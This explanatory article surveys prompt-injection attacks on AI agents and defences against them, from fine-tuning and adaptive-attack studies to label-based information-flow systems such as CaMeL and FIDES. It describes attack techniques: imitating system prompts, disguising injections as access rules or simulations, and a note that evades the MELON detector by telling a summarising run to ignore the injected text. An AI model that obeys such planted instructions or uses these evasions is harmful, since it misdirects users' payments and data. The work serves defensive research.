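Size explains the figures less well than that comparison suggests. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, about four times as many as Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, yet the command hijacked Ada 26% of the time. Babbage and Curie, the two GPT-3 models between Ada and Davinci in size, were hijacked 31% and 18% of the time, so the rate didn't rise steadily within the family either. Meta's OPT had the highest rate, at 46%. The scoring compared the output's wording with the attacker's text, so a model that merely repeated its input may have counted as hijacked.

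Sandoval and colleagues then trained three of the models to resist:

1. They put the user's text between a pair of tags, so that the model could see where it began and ended.
2. They planted commands inside the tags and paired each example with the right answer to the original task. For grammar correction, the right answer tidied up the whole text, including the planted command, and obeyed none of it.
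3. They fine-tuned Ada, Babbage and Curie on examples from four tasks: translation, grammar correction, summarisation and judging whether a text is positive or negative.

After the new training, the hijacking attacks never succeeded against any of the three models. The models were no larger, so the training must have caused the improvement. But the attacks came from the same toolkit as before, and nobody revised them to beat the new training.

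### How developers train models to resist

Later methods also mark where text came from and teach the model to treat it accordingly. They differ mainly in what the model learns from.

OpenAI used a method called the instruction hierarchy in GPT-4o mini. It ranks the sources of text, with the operator's system prompt above the user's request and the user's request above anything a tool returns. Developers then write two kinds of training examples. In the first kind, the instructions are compatible. For example, the system prompt asks for short replies, the user asks for a reply in French, and the right answer is short and in French. In the second, the instructions conflict. If an email returned by a tool contains a command to redirect all payments, the right answer is the one the model would have given without the command. The compatible examples stop the model from learning to ignore everything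 below the top rank.

**Preference training.** StruQ, a method from 2024, resembles the 2022 defence in that it marks off the data and trains the model on correct answers to inputs that contain injections. Its successor SecAlign also shows the model what a wrong answer looks like. Each training example has three parts: an input with a planted command, a good answer that does the user's task, and a bad answer that obeys the command. Training compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training began:

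margin = ln(new chance of good answer / old chance) − ln(new chance of bad answer / old chance)

loss = −ln σ(*β* × margin)

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant that the developer chooses. Training lowers the loss by widening the margin. Suppose the chance of the good answer rises from 40% to 80% and the chance of the bad answer falls from 40% to 4%. The margin grows from 0 to about 3.0, with 0.7 coming from the good answer and 2.3 from the bad one. Training on good answers alone reduces the chance of the bad answer only indirectly.

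**Reinforcement learning against an automated attacker.** The examples in the first two methods are usually fixed before training starts. In this one, a second model keeps writing new attacks:

1. The attacker writes an injection for a simulated task, such as an email in the mailbox that the assistant will search.
2. The agent works on the user's task with its tools, and a program checks whether it finished the task and whether it took the attacker's action.
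3. The attacker earns a reward if the agent took the harmful action. The agent earns one if it finished the task without doing so.
4. Training adjusts both models, and the cycle repeats.

The agent's reward has to depend on finishing the task, because otherwise the agent could earn it by refusing every payment. This method takes more compute because each example requires a full run of the agent. It also protects only against attacks that the attacker model can find.

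### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Defences trained on fixed examples did badly once attackers could adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it, adapted that attack to the defence and ran it with ample computing power. These attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

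Meta SecAlign, which applies SecAlign's method to an agent's tool use, had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues raised the rate to 96% on the same benchmark with an automated search that kept rewriting the attacks. They also used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack StruQ. It succeeded in every case they tried, usually by imitating a system prompt. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify who is speaking partly from the wording.

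The figure from the fixed list better reflects the risk from a criminal with one email to send, and the figure from the search is more relevant if the attacker can practise on a copy of the model.

Other kinds of defence fared little better. Two of them only changed the prompt, one by marking off parts of the input and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. One successful injection was written as an access rule that required the agent to invite a stranger to the workspace before doing what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help here, because the injection presents the invitation as a step towards fulfilling that request. An attacker could similarly email the invoice assistant that a small test transfer is required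 before Dana's payment can go through.

Four of the defences were filters that scan text for injections. The search beat three of them over 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool results. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the tool results, not the user. An attacker who knew this added a note telling any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the injected instructions. The agent then followed them only in the real run, and the attack succeeded 95% of the time.

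Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which over 500 people attacked the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. A defence that survives automated attack may therefore still fail against human attackers.

These results are stronger evidence that researchers test defences poorly than that all training fails. Nasr and colleagues did not limit attackers to the resources a real criminal might have, and most of the published defences they attacked were trained on examples prepared in advance. They point to earlier work on image classifiers, where training gave meaningful robustness only when it searched for new attacks at every step, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. That supports training against an automated attacker, though it doesn't establish that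 the method works as well for language models.

### Comparing developers

If resistance came mainly from capability, the most capable models should be the hardest to hijack, whoever made them. In the public competition described earlier, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues report attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models tended to be hijacked less often: the correlation between attack success rate and score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was −0.31. This is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.55 in size when there are only 13 models.

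Nguyen and colleagues found a similar result with INFUSE, a benchmark of injections planted in coding agents' files and terminal output. They tested 19 models on 40 computing tasks with 56 kinds of attack. The attack success rate averaged 19.6% and ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, though the 3.2% came from runs that were cut short. Across the 16 models they plotted, the correlation between attack success rate and score on MMLU-Pro, an academic test, was −0.28.

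The samples are small, so capability might help a good deal or not at all. By a standard calculation, the competition's result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.74 to +0.29, and INFUSE's with one from −0.68 to +0.25. Capability clearly isn't the only factor, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

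Comparing models of different sizes from the same generation removes some of the differences in training. In INFUSE, attacks on two Gemma 3 models succeeded less often against the larger model (13.8%) than the smaller one (18.7%). Attacks on two Qwen2.5 models succeeded more often against the larger model (25.7%) than the smaller one (20.9%).

The competition's best evidence that capability improves resistance comes from three Anthropic models. From least to most capable, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. However, even if capability had no effect, three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six. Haiku also reasoned before acting during the competition while the other two did not, and Anthropic may have improved its training between releases.

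A third benchmark shows how much one weak model can skew the results. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) put injections into copies of sites such as Gmail and Amazon, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link.

| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
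|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |

Across all six models, the correlation between the two columns is −0.02. Without Llama 4 Maverick, which had the second-lowest attack success rate but could hardly complete a task even without an attack, the correlation is −0.73. That would suggest that capability strongly protects against attacks, but five models are too few to trust that figure.

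GPT-5 had the lowest rate in that test, but in INFUSE it was among the more vulnerable models, at 26.3%. Nguyen and colleagues found that it often treated instructions planted in files as setup steps for the user's task and carried them out along with the task. Such diligence makes a coding agent more useful, but attackers can exploit it. GPT-5 still finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so the user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

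Training a model to resist injection doesn't by itself guarantee that it will be robust. Meta's SecAlign-70B, which had such training, was also tested in the competition. Dziemian and colleagues group it with the open-weight models, which were generally less robust than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Attack success can also change when capability and training stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues added explicit warnings about injection to the prompts of five models and tested them on a selection of the INFUSE benchmark's most effective attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%, though the attacks were not written to beat the warnings. With the warnings, one Gemini model completed many more of its ordinary tasks and a Gemma model completed fewer. The harness also affected attack success. Of 456 attacks that had worked in the benchmark's simple harness, only 22% worked when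 the same models ran in Claude Code or Codex.

### Attacks that work on many models

Attacks that work on a robust model usually work on weaker ones too. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. Korgul and colleagues found a similar pattern on their website copies. Injections that had worked on GPT-5 worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that had worked on DeepSeek-R1.

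The robust models therefore seem to share the other models' weaknesses but have fewer of them. Participants in the competition used one template to tell the agent that it was inside a simulation and offer it a fake control panel. With small changes of wording, the template worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Some of this overlap may exist because participants could see an attack succeed on one model and adapt it for another.

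Attackers get the most from their effort by developing an attack against the strongest model available and then using it everywhere. An operator who uses a robust model blocks much of what attackers have developed against weaker ones. Switching to another model of similar strength, in the hope that its weaknesses differ, would help less.

### Injections on real web pages

The injections that people have left on web pages are much easier to resist. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the planted instructions they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, for 5,200 runs in all. Small models followed the instruction in 4.2% of runs, medium-sized models in 0.6%, large models in 1.2% and closed commercial models in 0.6%. Above the smallest size, larger models did no better. Summarising a page is a simpler task than those a full agent carries out, so these rates don't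 show how often a browsing assistant would follow a planted instruction to send money.

The page's format made about as much difference as the model's size. Models obeyed the injected instructions 3.9% of the time when given plain text and 1.1% of the time when given the page's HTML. Most of the instructions were in places a human visitor would not see, such as comments and metadata. A model reading the HTML can tell that this text was hidden, but conversion to plain text makes a hidden comment look like an ordinary sentence. Part of the improvement was spurious, because the HTML was sometimes too long for a model to process and the run failed.

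Commercial models also pointed out the planted instruction in 25.1% of runs, compared with 4.8% for small models. But in six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway.

### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

Comparing one developer's models on the same tests avoids comparing different companies' methods. Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 includes a benchmark built from a later round of the public competition, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. The chance that a single attempt succeeds fell from 0.5% for Opus 4.8 to 0.2% for Opus 5, and the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds fell from 5.5% to 2.0%.

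Anthropic also ran three tests with attacks that people or automated tools had refined against Claude models. The table shows results for models that reasoned before acting and had no additional safeguards. Each row is a separate test, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 5.5% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
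| Coding, per attempt | 7.03% | 0.31% | 0.56% | 0.45% |
| Using a computer through its screen, per attempt | 7.14% | 2.25% | 0.54% | 0.82% |
| Browsing the web, per attempt | 31.5% | 0.93% | 3.70% | 29.7% |

Opus 5 is both newer and more capable than Opus 4.8, so comparing them can't separate the effect of training from that of capability. Mythos 5 was at least as capable overall as any model in the table, yet web-browsing attacks succeeded against it almost as often as against Opus 4.8. The less capable Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the four in browsing and coding, but the least resistant to the competition attacks. If capability improved resistance in general, the rankings would probably not differ so much between settings. The differences are consistent with training that covered some settings better than others, although Anthropic doesn't disclose what it changed.

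They also show why one good score is weak evidence. When Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic's June card reported that the model had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. Yet a different Claude model would have been a better choice for a browsing agent.

The coding row may overstate the newer models' resistance, because Anthropic tested them by replaying attacks that its automated attacker had tuned on earlier models. The attacker didn't adapt to Opus 5 itself. In the screen-based test, however, the attacker could refine its attacks directly against the test cases.

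Extra reasoning at run time had no consistent effect. Letting Opus 4.8 reason before acting cut the success rate of coding attacks from 17.4% to 7.0% but raised that of browsing attacks from 17.8% to 31.5%. Because the model was the same, neither its size nor its training can explain these changes.

OpenAI's results on the competition attacks barely improved from one generation to the next. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against Sol, the most capable version of the newer GPT-5.6. By contrast, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was nearly two-thirds lower than against its predecessor. Resistance did rise with capability within the GPT-5.6 family, where attackers succeeded 30.4% of the time against Terra and 43.9% against Luna, both less capable than Sol.

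In September, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 in its card as the company's most robust model so far on the same competition benchmark. The tests included handing blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so the result doesn't show how much Fable 5.1 itself improved.

Safeguards of this kind can matter more than the choice of model. For browsing, Anthropic offers a mode in which one classifier checks incoming tool results for injections and another checks the agent's actions before they happen. Without this mode, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded almost 30% of the time. With it on, none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. The attacks had not been developed against the classifiers, so an attacker who studied the classifiers might do better.

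### What happens when an attacker tries again

A low rate for one attempt can still mean a high rate for many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. A single attempt beat Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the formula introduced earlier would predict:

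ASR at 10 = 1 − (1 − 0.047)^10 ≈ 38%

ASR at 100 = 1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 99%

The prediction is close for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred. Other tests show the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that in a screen-based test, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
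| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, screen-based test | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, competition attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overshoots because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. The first few attempts break the easy ones, and later attempts mostly fail against the hard ones.

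Opus 4.5's figures almost exactly match a simple model in which attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working in the other 63%. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. It rises to about 34% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred, where it levels off. Three data points can't prove that this is the true pattern, and a wide spread of difficulties would fit them too. After a thousand attempts, the rate would still be 63% under the simple model, but it would be higher if some scenarios are very hard to attack rather than impossible.

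Anthropic's card shows that successful attacks on Opus 5 were concentrated in a few scenarios. In the screen-based test, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in one of the 14 scenarios, where about one attempt in 13 worked. In the browsing test, attacks succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios. If each attempt had independently had the average chance of success, attacks would have succeeded in about 40.

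Individual attacks also vary in how reliably they work. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had once worked on a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked on it again, although new attempts against the same models rarely succeeded. An attacker who reuses a working text will therefore succeed much more often than the average success rate suggests.

Real attackers face obstacles that these tests remove. They usually can't see the agent's task or measure their success, and repeated attempts make it more likely that somebody will notice. But they can also spread their attempts over many victims. The Fable 5.1 card gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the average chance of success is 0.2%, two of the thousand assistants will obey on average, even if their outcomes are not independent. When the assistants run the same model, most emails may catch nobody,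 while an occasional one catches dozens.

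## How does information-flow control protect an agent whose model has been fooled?

Even a well-trained model will occasionally obey malicious instructions in an email, and the harm depends on what the harness then lets it do. Information-flow control labels data by source and secrecy, and blocks actions that untrusted data shouldn't influence or that would send secret data to the wrong place. If a stranger's email fools the model into attempting a payment, the harness can block the payment because it depends on that email.

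In tests, information-flow control stopped nearly every injection, including ones that attackers had revised. It also kept agents from finishing many legitimate tasks. It protects a user only if the labels and rules suit the task.

### Labels for source and secrecy

In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning described information-flow control, in which every piece of data has a security label and fixed rules determine where data with that label may go. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) places several recent defences for agents in this tradition. Labels let the system allow or block a payment based on where the account number came from, whereas a permission only determines whether the assistant may use the payment tool at all.

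In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give each piece of data two labels. An integrity label records who could have written it, and a confidentiality label records who may see it. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind. Anything a model writes after reading an untrusted email is therefore untrusted, even if the model ignored the email.

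More detailed labels list people. Suppose the assistant summarises Dana's invoice together with the user's budget. Dana wrote the invoice, and only she and the user may see it. The user wrote the budget and shares it with an accountant. The summary's labels are then:

possible writers = {Dana} ∪ {user} = {Dana, user}

permitted readers = {Dana, user} ∩ {user, accountant} = {user}

The assistant is allowed to show the summary to the user, but not to send it to Dana, who would see the budget, or to the accountant, who would see the invoice.

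Before each tool call, the harness compares the labels with the rule for that tool. Costa and colleagues use two basic rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to act and the details of the action come from trusted data.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The second rule stops a planted command from making the assistant send Dana the budget. The rule doesn't prevent injection by itself, so a planted command could still make the assistant send Dana her own invoice repeatedly.

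The strictest formal goal is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. Let *A*(*t*, *u*) be the consequential actions an agent takes when its trusted input is *t* and its untrusted input is *u*. Noninterference requires that

*A*(*t*, *u*) = *A*(*t*, *u*′) for every *t*, *u* and *u*′

In other words, changing an email must never change a payment. This rule would defeat every planted command, but it would also prevent the assistant from paying the amount on Dana's invoice, because a different invoice should lead to a different payment.

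The same definition works for secrets, with secret data in place of *u* and whatever outsiders can observe in place of *A*. Costa and colleagues consider it too strict here too, because an agent that had read anything secret could hardly do anything an outsider might notice. They settle for a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which prevents an agent from passing secret data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. The agent's choice of actions may still reveal something about that data. If the assistant emails Dana only when the user's balance is above $5,000, she can learn about the balance from an email that never mentions it.

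### Two models instead of one

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and calls tools. Untrusted text goes only to a quarantined model, which has no tools.

Ordinary software passes information between the quarantined model and the privileged model. When the quarantined model extracts the amount from Dana's invoice, the software stores it under a name such as "$amount". The privileged model can call the payment tool with "$amount" without seeing the number or any hidden text that came with it. If the invoice contains a planted command to redirect all future payments, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't make payments.

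Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind described a flaw in this design. The quarantined model can still be fooled about the information it extracts. If the privileged model asks for the account number on an invoice, hidden text can make the quarantined model return a criminal's number instead. The privileged model then passes that number to the payment tool without reading it. The agent still takes the same steps, but one of them now uses data the attacker chose.

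### Dana's invoice in CaMeL

DeepMind researchers Debenedetti and colleagues addressed this flaw in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request alone, before any software opens the mailbox. The program is in a restricted form of the programming language Python. A custom interpreter runs it and tracks which values it derived from which others.

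For "pay the invoice Dana sent me", the program might look like this:

```
1  email = find_email(sender="Dana", about="invoice")
2  bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account",
                                email, output=Bill)
3  send_money(recipient=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
4  tell_user("Paid", bill.amount, "to", bill.account)
```

"Bill" is a form with room for one amount and one account number. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of CaMeL, describe its labels as a record of each value's sources and permitted readers. The interpreter would handle the four lines as follows:

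| Line | Data and its source | Permitted readers | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The email, from whoever wrote it | User and Dana | Runs the search, which needs no check |
| 2 | The amount and account number, from the email | User and Dana | Runs the quarantined model and accepts only a completed form |
| 3 | The same amount and account number | User and Dana | Checks the payment rule, then pays or stops |
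| 4 | A message containing both | User and Dana | Shows it to the user |

Suppose the email contains the hidden command to send all future payments to a new account and leave the change out of reports. No line of the program changes where future payments go. The email can't add such a line or remove line 4, because the privileged model finished the program before line 1 ran, so the user will see the account number that the assistant paid.

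But the hidden text can still make the quarantined model put the criminal's account number in the form on line 2. A forged invoice has the same effect without any hidden text. In both cases, line 3 will pay the criminal unless a rule stops it.

A rule in CaMeL is a short function that receives the tool call and its labels, and allows or denies the call. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the payment rule that CaMeL uses in the AgentDojo benchmark. The rule allows a payment only if the recipient comes from the user's request and is allowed to see all the payment details. The account number on line 3 comes from the email, so the interpreter blocks the payment to the criminal. It would also block a payment to the real Dana, because both account numbers have the same label.

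An operator could solve this by having the program take the account number from the user's saved payees, and changing the rule to accept that source:

```
3  account = saved_payee("Dana").account
4  send_money(recipient=account, amount=bill.amount)
```

Now the payment never uses the account number on a forged invoice. The user might still pay Dana for work she hasn't billed, but no money goes to the criminal.

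The rule doesn't cover the amount, which still comes from the email. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet. The agent looks up the price online, and a planted web page can raise the price it finds. Nikolaou and colleagues write a stricter rule that forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data, but it would block every invoice whose amount the user hadn't typed in. A compromise would be to allow untrusted amounts up to $500 and ask the user about larger ones, including Dana's $1,240.

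The design also helps protect privacy because, as Willison points out, the company that runs the privileged model never sees the user's email. Extracting an amount is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be smaller and may be able to run on the user's computer.

### FIDES: labels inside the loop

CaMeL plans every step in advance. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses its next action after each result. Its harness labels the whole conversation and updates the label as the model reads more.

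When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening it makes the conversation untrusted, and from then on the rules block consequential actions.

Some requests can't be completed without learning something from untrusted text. Suppose the user types "if Dana says the logo is finished, pay her $1,240 at her usual account". FIDES can handle this in four steps:

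1. The model searches the mailbox, and the harness hides the email in a variable.
2. The model asks the quarantined model whether the email says the logo is finished, and allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
3. The model opens the answer.
4. If the answer is "yes", the model pays Dana.

The answer comes from untrusted text, but a single "yes" or "no" can't contain a command. FIDES therefore includes the data's type in its label, so a rule can accept an untrusted "yes" where it would reject an untrusted paragraph. A forged email could still make the assistant pay Dana too early, but it couldn't change the amount or the recipient. But ten yes-or-no answers together can encode any of 1,024 messages, so a cautious rule would also limit the number of answers.

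Treating untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement. Declassification, the corresponding exception for secrets, lets more people see a piece of data. For example, if Dana asks the assistant to send her accountant a copy of the receipt, somebody has to add the accountant to the receipt's permitted readers. An agent that allowed neither exception would be very safe but would refuse a lot of ordinary work.

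Users can make some of these exceptions themselves. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) extends FIDES with a system called Prudentia, which can ask the user to endorse text before the model reads it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. However, the user may unknowingly endorse hidden text in the email unless the harness displays it. Prudentia has no equivalent request for declassifying private information. Its designers prefer to ask about each action because whether to share the information depends so much on the situation.

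### How much security, and at what cost?

Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. They compared an ordinary agent with FIDES, running each with and without the rules enforced. The table shows how many injections succeeded, after the researchers checked them by hand, and the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
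|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text prevented most attacks by itself, but only the rules stopped them all. The rules greatly reduced how many tasks the ordinary agent completed, because the first untrusted message it read made the rest of the conversation untrusted. FIDES hid such messages and completed about 8 percentage points more of its tasks on average under the same rules. With o1, a model that reasons before acting, the advantage was 16 points. Much of that gain came from o1 using the variables correctly, which GPT-4o often failed to do.

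Some of the remaining failures were intended, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. In another task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It identified one by its amount, without opening the untrusted descriptions, and changed the password. This broke no rule, but the agent had ignored most of the evidence.

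The zeros may overstate the protection. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real operator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. They also didn't count attacks that changed only the text of an answer. A planted review could change which hotel the agent recommends without breaking any rule about tool calls, and the user may then book the wrong hotel.

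Ma and colleagues later tested CaMeL on 57 of AgentDojo's tasks, in banking, travel and Slack, using newer models and injections revised over six rounds.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
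| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL's protection hardly depended on the model, as expected of a defence outside it. No attack succeeded in the banking or Slack tasks with any of the five models. The few successes were all in the travel tasks. Some of these may have changed only the agent's text, like the apparent successes Costa and colleagues had found in travel.

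CaMeL reduced utility by 25 to 51 percentage points. The loss didn't shrink steadily as models improved. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the most tasks without a defence but also lost the most utility with one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL prevented about one attack in a hundred and reduced utility by 30 points. That looks like a poor trade-off, though the attacks went through only six rounds of revision and a determined attacker might try many more.

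Ma and colleagues also tested ROPE, a system that several of them had designed. ROPE blocks a tool call if a sensitive detail, such as the recipient, comes from untrusted content, but it doesn't fix the plan in advance. With GPT-4o-mini it completed 59.6% of tasks, more than twice as many as CaMeL. It was less secure than CaMeL, and attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time overall and 11.4% of the time in Slack.

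Kolluri and colleagues argue against comparing these systems with an undefended agent that acts freely, because in practice such an agent needs a person to approve each consequential action. They argue for comparing how much each agent can do without approval. Using OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, they found that an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks without any approval, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. Prudentia does better than FIDES because it tells the model about the labels and rules, so the model can look for a way to do the task without breaking the rules.

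This is a good argument for companies that already require approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 approvals over the whole benchmark, compared with 37 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks. A company that lets its agent act unsupervised would still mainly notice the lost utility.

Hiding untrusted text can even help an agent complete tasks that don't depend on that text. Kolluri and colleagues also tested agents that had to comment on a web post or upvote it while attackers tried to distract them with other text on the page. The attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted Prudentia. With every model, Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent and needed no approvals. These tasks suit the method unusually well because the agent never has to read the post.

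### When the plan has to change

AgentDojo scores may overstate how well systems that plan everything in advance work. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing a result. They built 60 tasks that all require this, in shopping, software projects and daily life. These tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first.

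According to Ma and colleagues, CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model that Li and colleagues tried. No attack succeeded either, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent completed no tasks. The fixed plan may not be the only cause of the failure to complete tasks, since CaMeL also needs new rules for each new set of tools.

ROPE's results on the same tasks suggest that tracking information need not reduce task completion so much. With GPT-4o-mini, an agent using ROPE completed 43.3% of the tasks, compared with 46.7% for an undefended agent, and revised attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, completion fell further, from 36.7% to 25.0%.

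A program can prepare for some surprises by including branches, such as "if the invoice is missing, ask Dana for it". Xiang and colleagues argue that nobody can list every error in advance, especially in work such as debugging, where each repair changes what goes wrong next. They also argue that an attacker who can cause an error can choose which branch the program takes.

CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, handles the simpler case where the first plan would break a rule. It translates the program into a diagram of all the paths it could take and checks each path against the rules before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the checker sends a description of that path to the privileged model, which rewrites the program. In the invoice example, the description could show that the account number comes from an email, and the model could switch to the saved payee. This is safe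 because no model has read any untrusted text yet, but for the same reason it doesn't help when the email contains something unexpected.

In March 2026, Xiang and colleagues proposed a way to change plans after reading untrusted text. The agent would keep a structured record of its task, including the steps it has taken, the steps it intends to take and the source of each instruction. Changing the plan would work like this:

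1. The agent reads a result and proposes a change to the record, such as a new step.
2. The harness sends the record and the proposed change to a second model, which acts as a judge. The judge never sees the email or web page behind the proposal.
3. The judge decides whether the change makes sense for the user's task. If the request is ambiguous, the harness can ask the user.
4. If the change passes, the agent updates its plan and the rules that go with it.

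Suppose Dana's email says that her invoices are now on a billing site. The proposed change would be "download the invoice from Dana's billing site; source: email", which fits the user's request. A planted command might produce "forward the mailbox to a new address; source: email", which doesn't. The judge reads only a line or two, so an attacker has much less room to persuade it.

The judge can still make mistakes. Some of the attacker's words may survive in the record, such as in the name of a website or software package. A new account number would look as plausible to the judge as it did to the agent, because the record contains no further evidence about who owns the account. Xiang and colleagues accept that using a model as the judge rules out a complete formal guarantee. They aim to make easy attacks fail and difficult ones require substantial resources, and they support the design with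 examples rather than tests.

### Labels that spread too far, or not far enough

If everything derived from untrusted data is labeled untrusted, an agent can gradually lose the ability to act. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this label creep and warns that it can make an agent unusable. This happened to the ordinary agent in the FIDES tests.

It helps to label each field of a record separately. A bank writes a transaction's date and amount, but the sender writes the description, so the harness can trust the first two and hide the third. Costa and colleagues also mention research that identifies which messages influenced a model's answer and regenerates the answer from only those. If Dana's email had no influence, the new answer doesn't have to inherit the email's label. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating the influence of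 different sources inside a model as unsolved.

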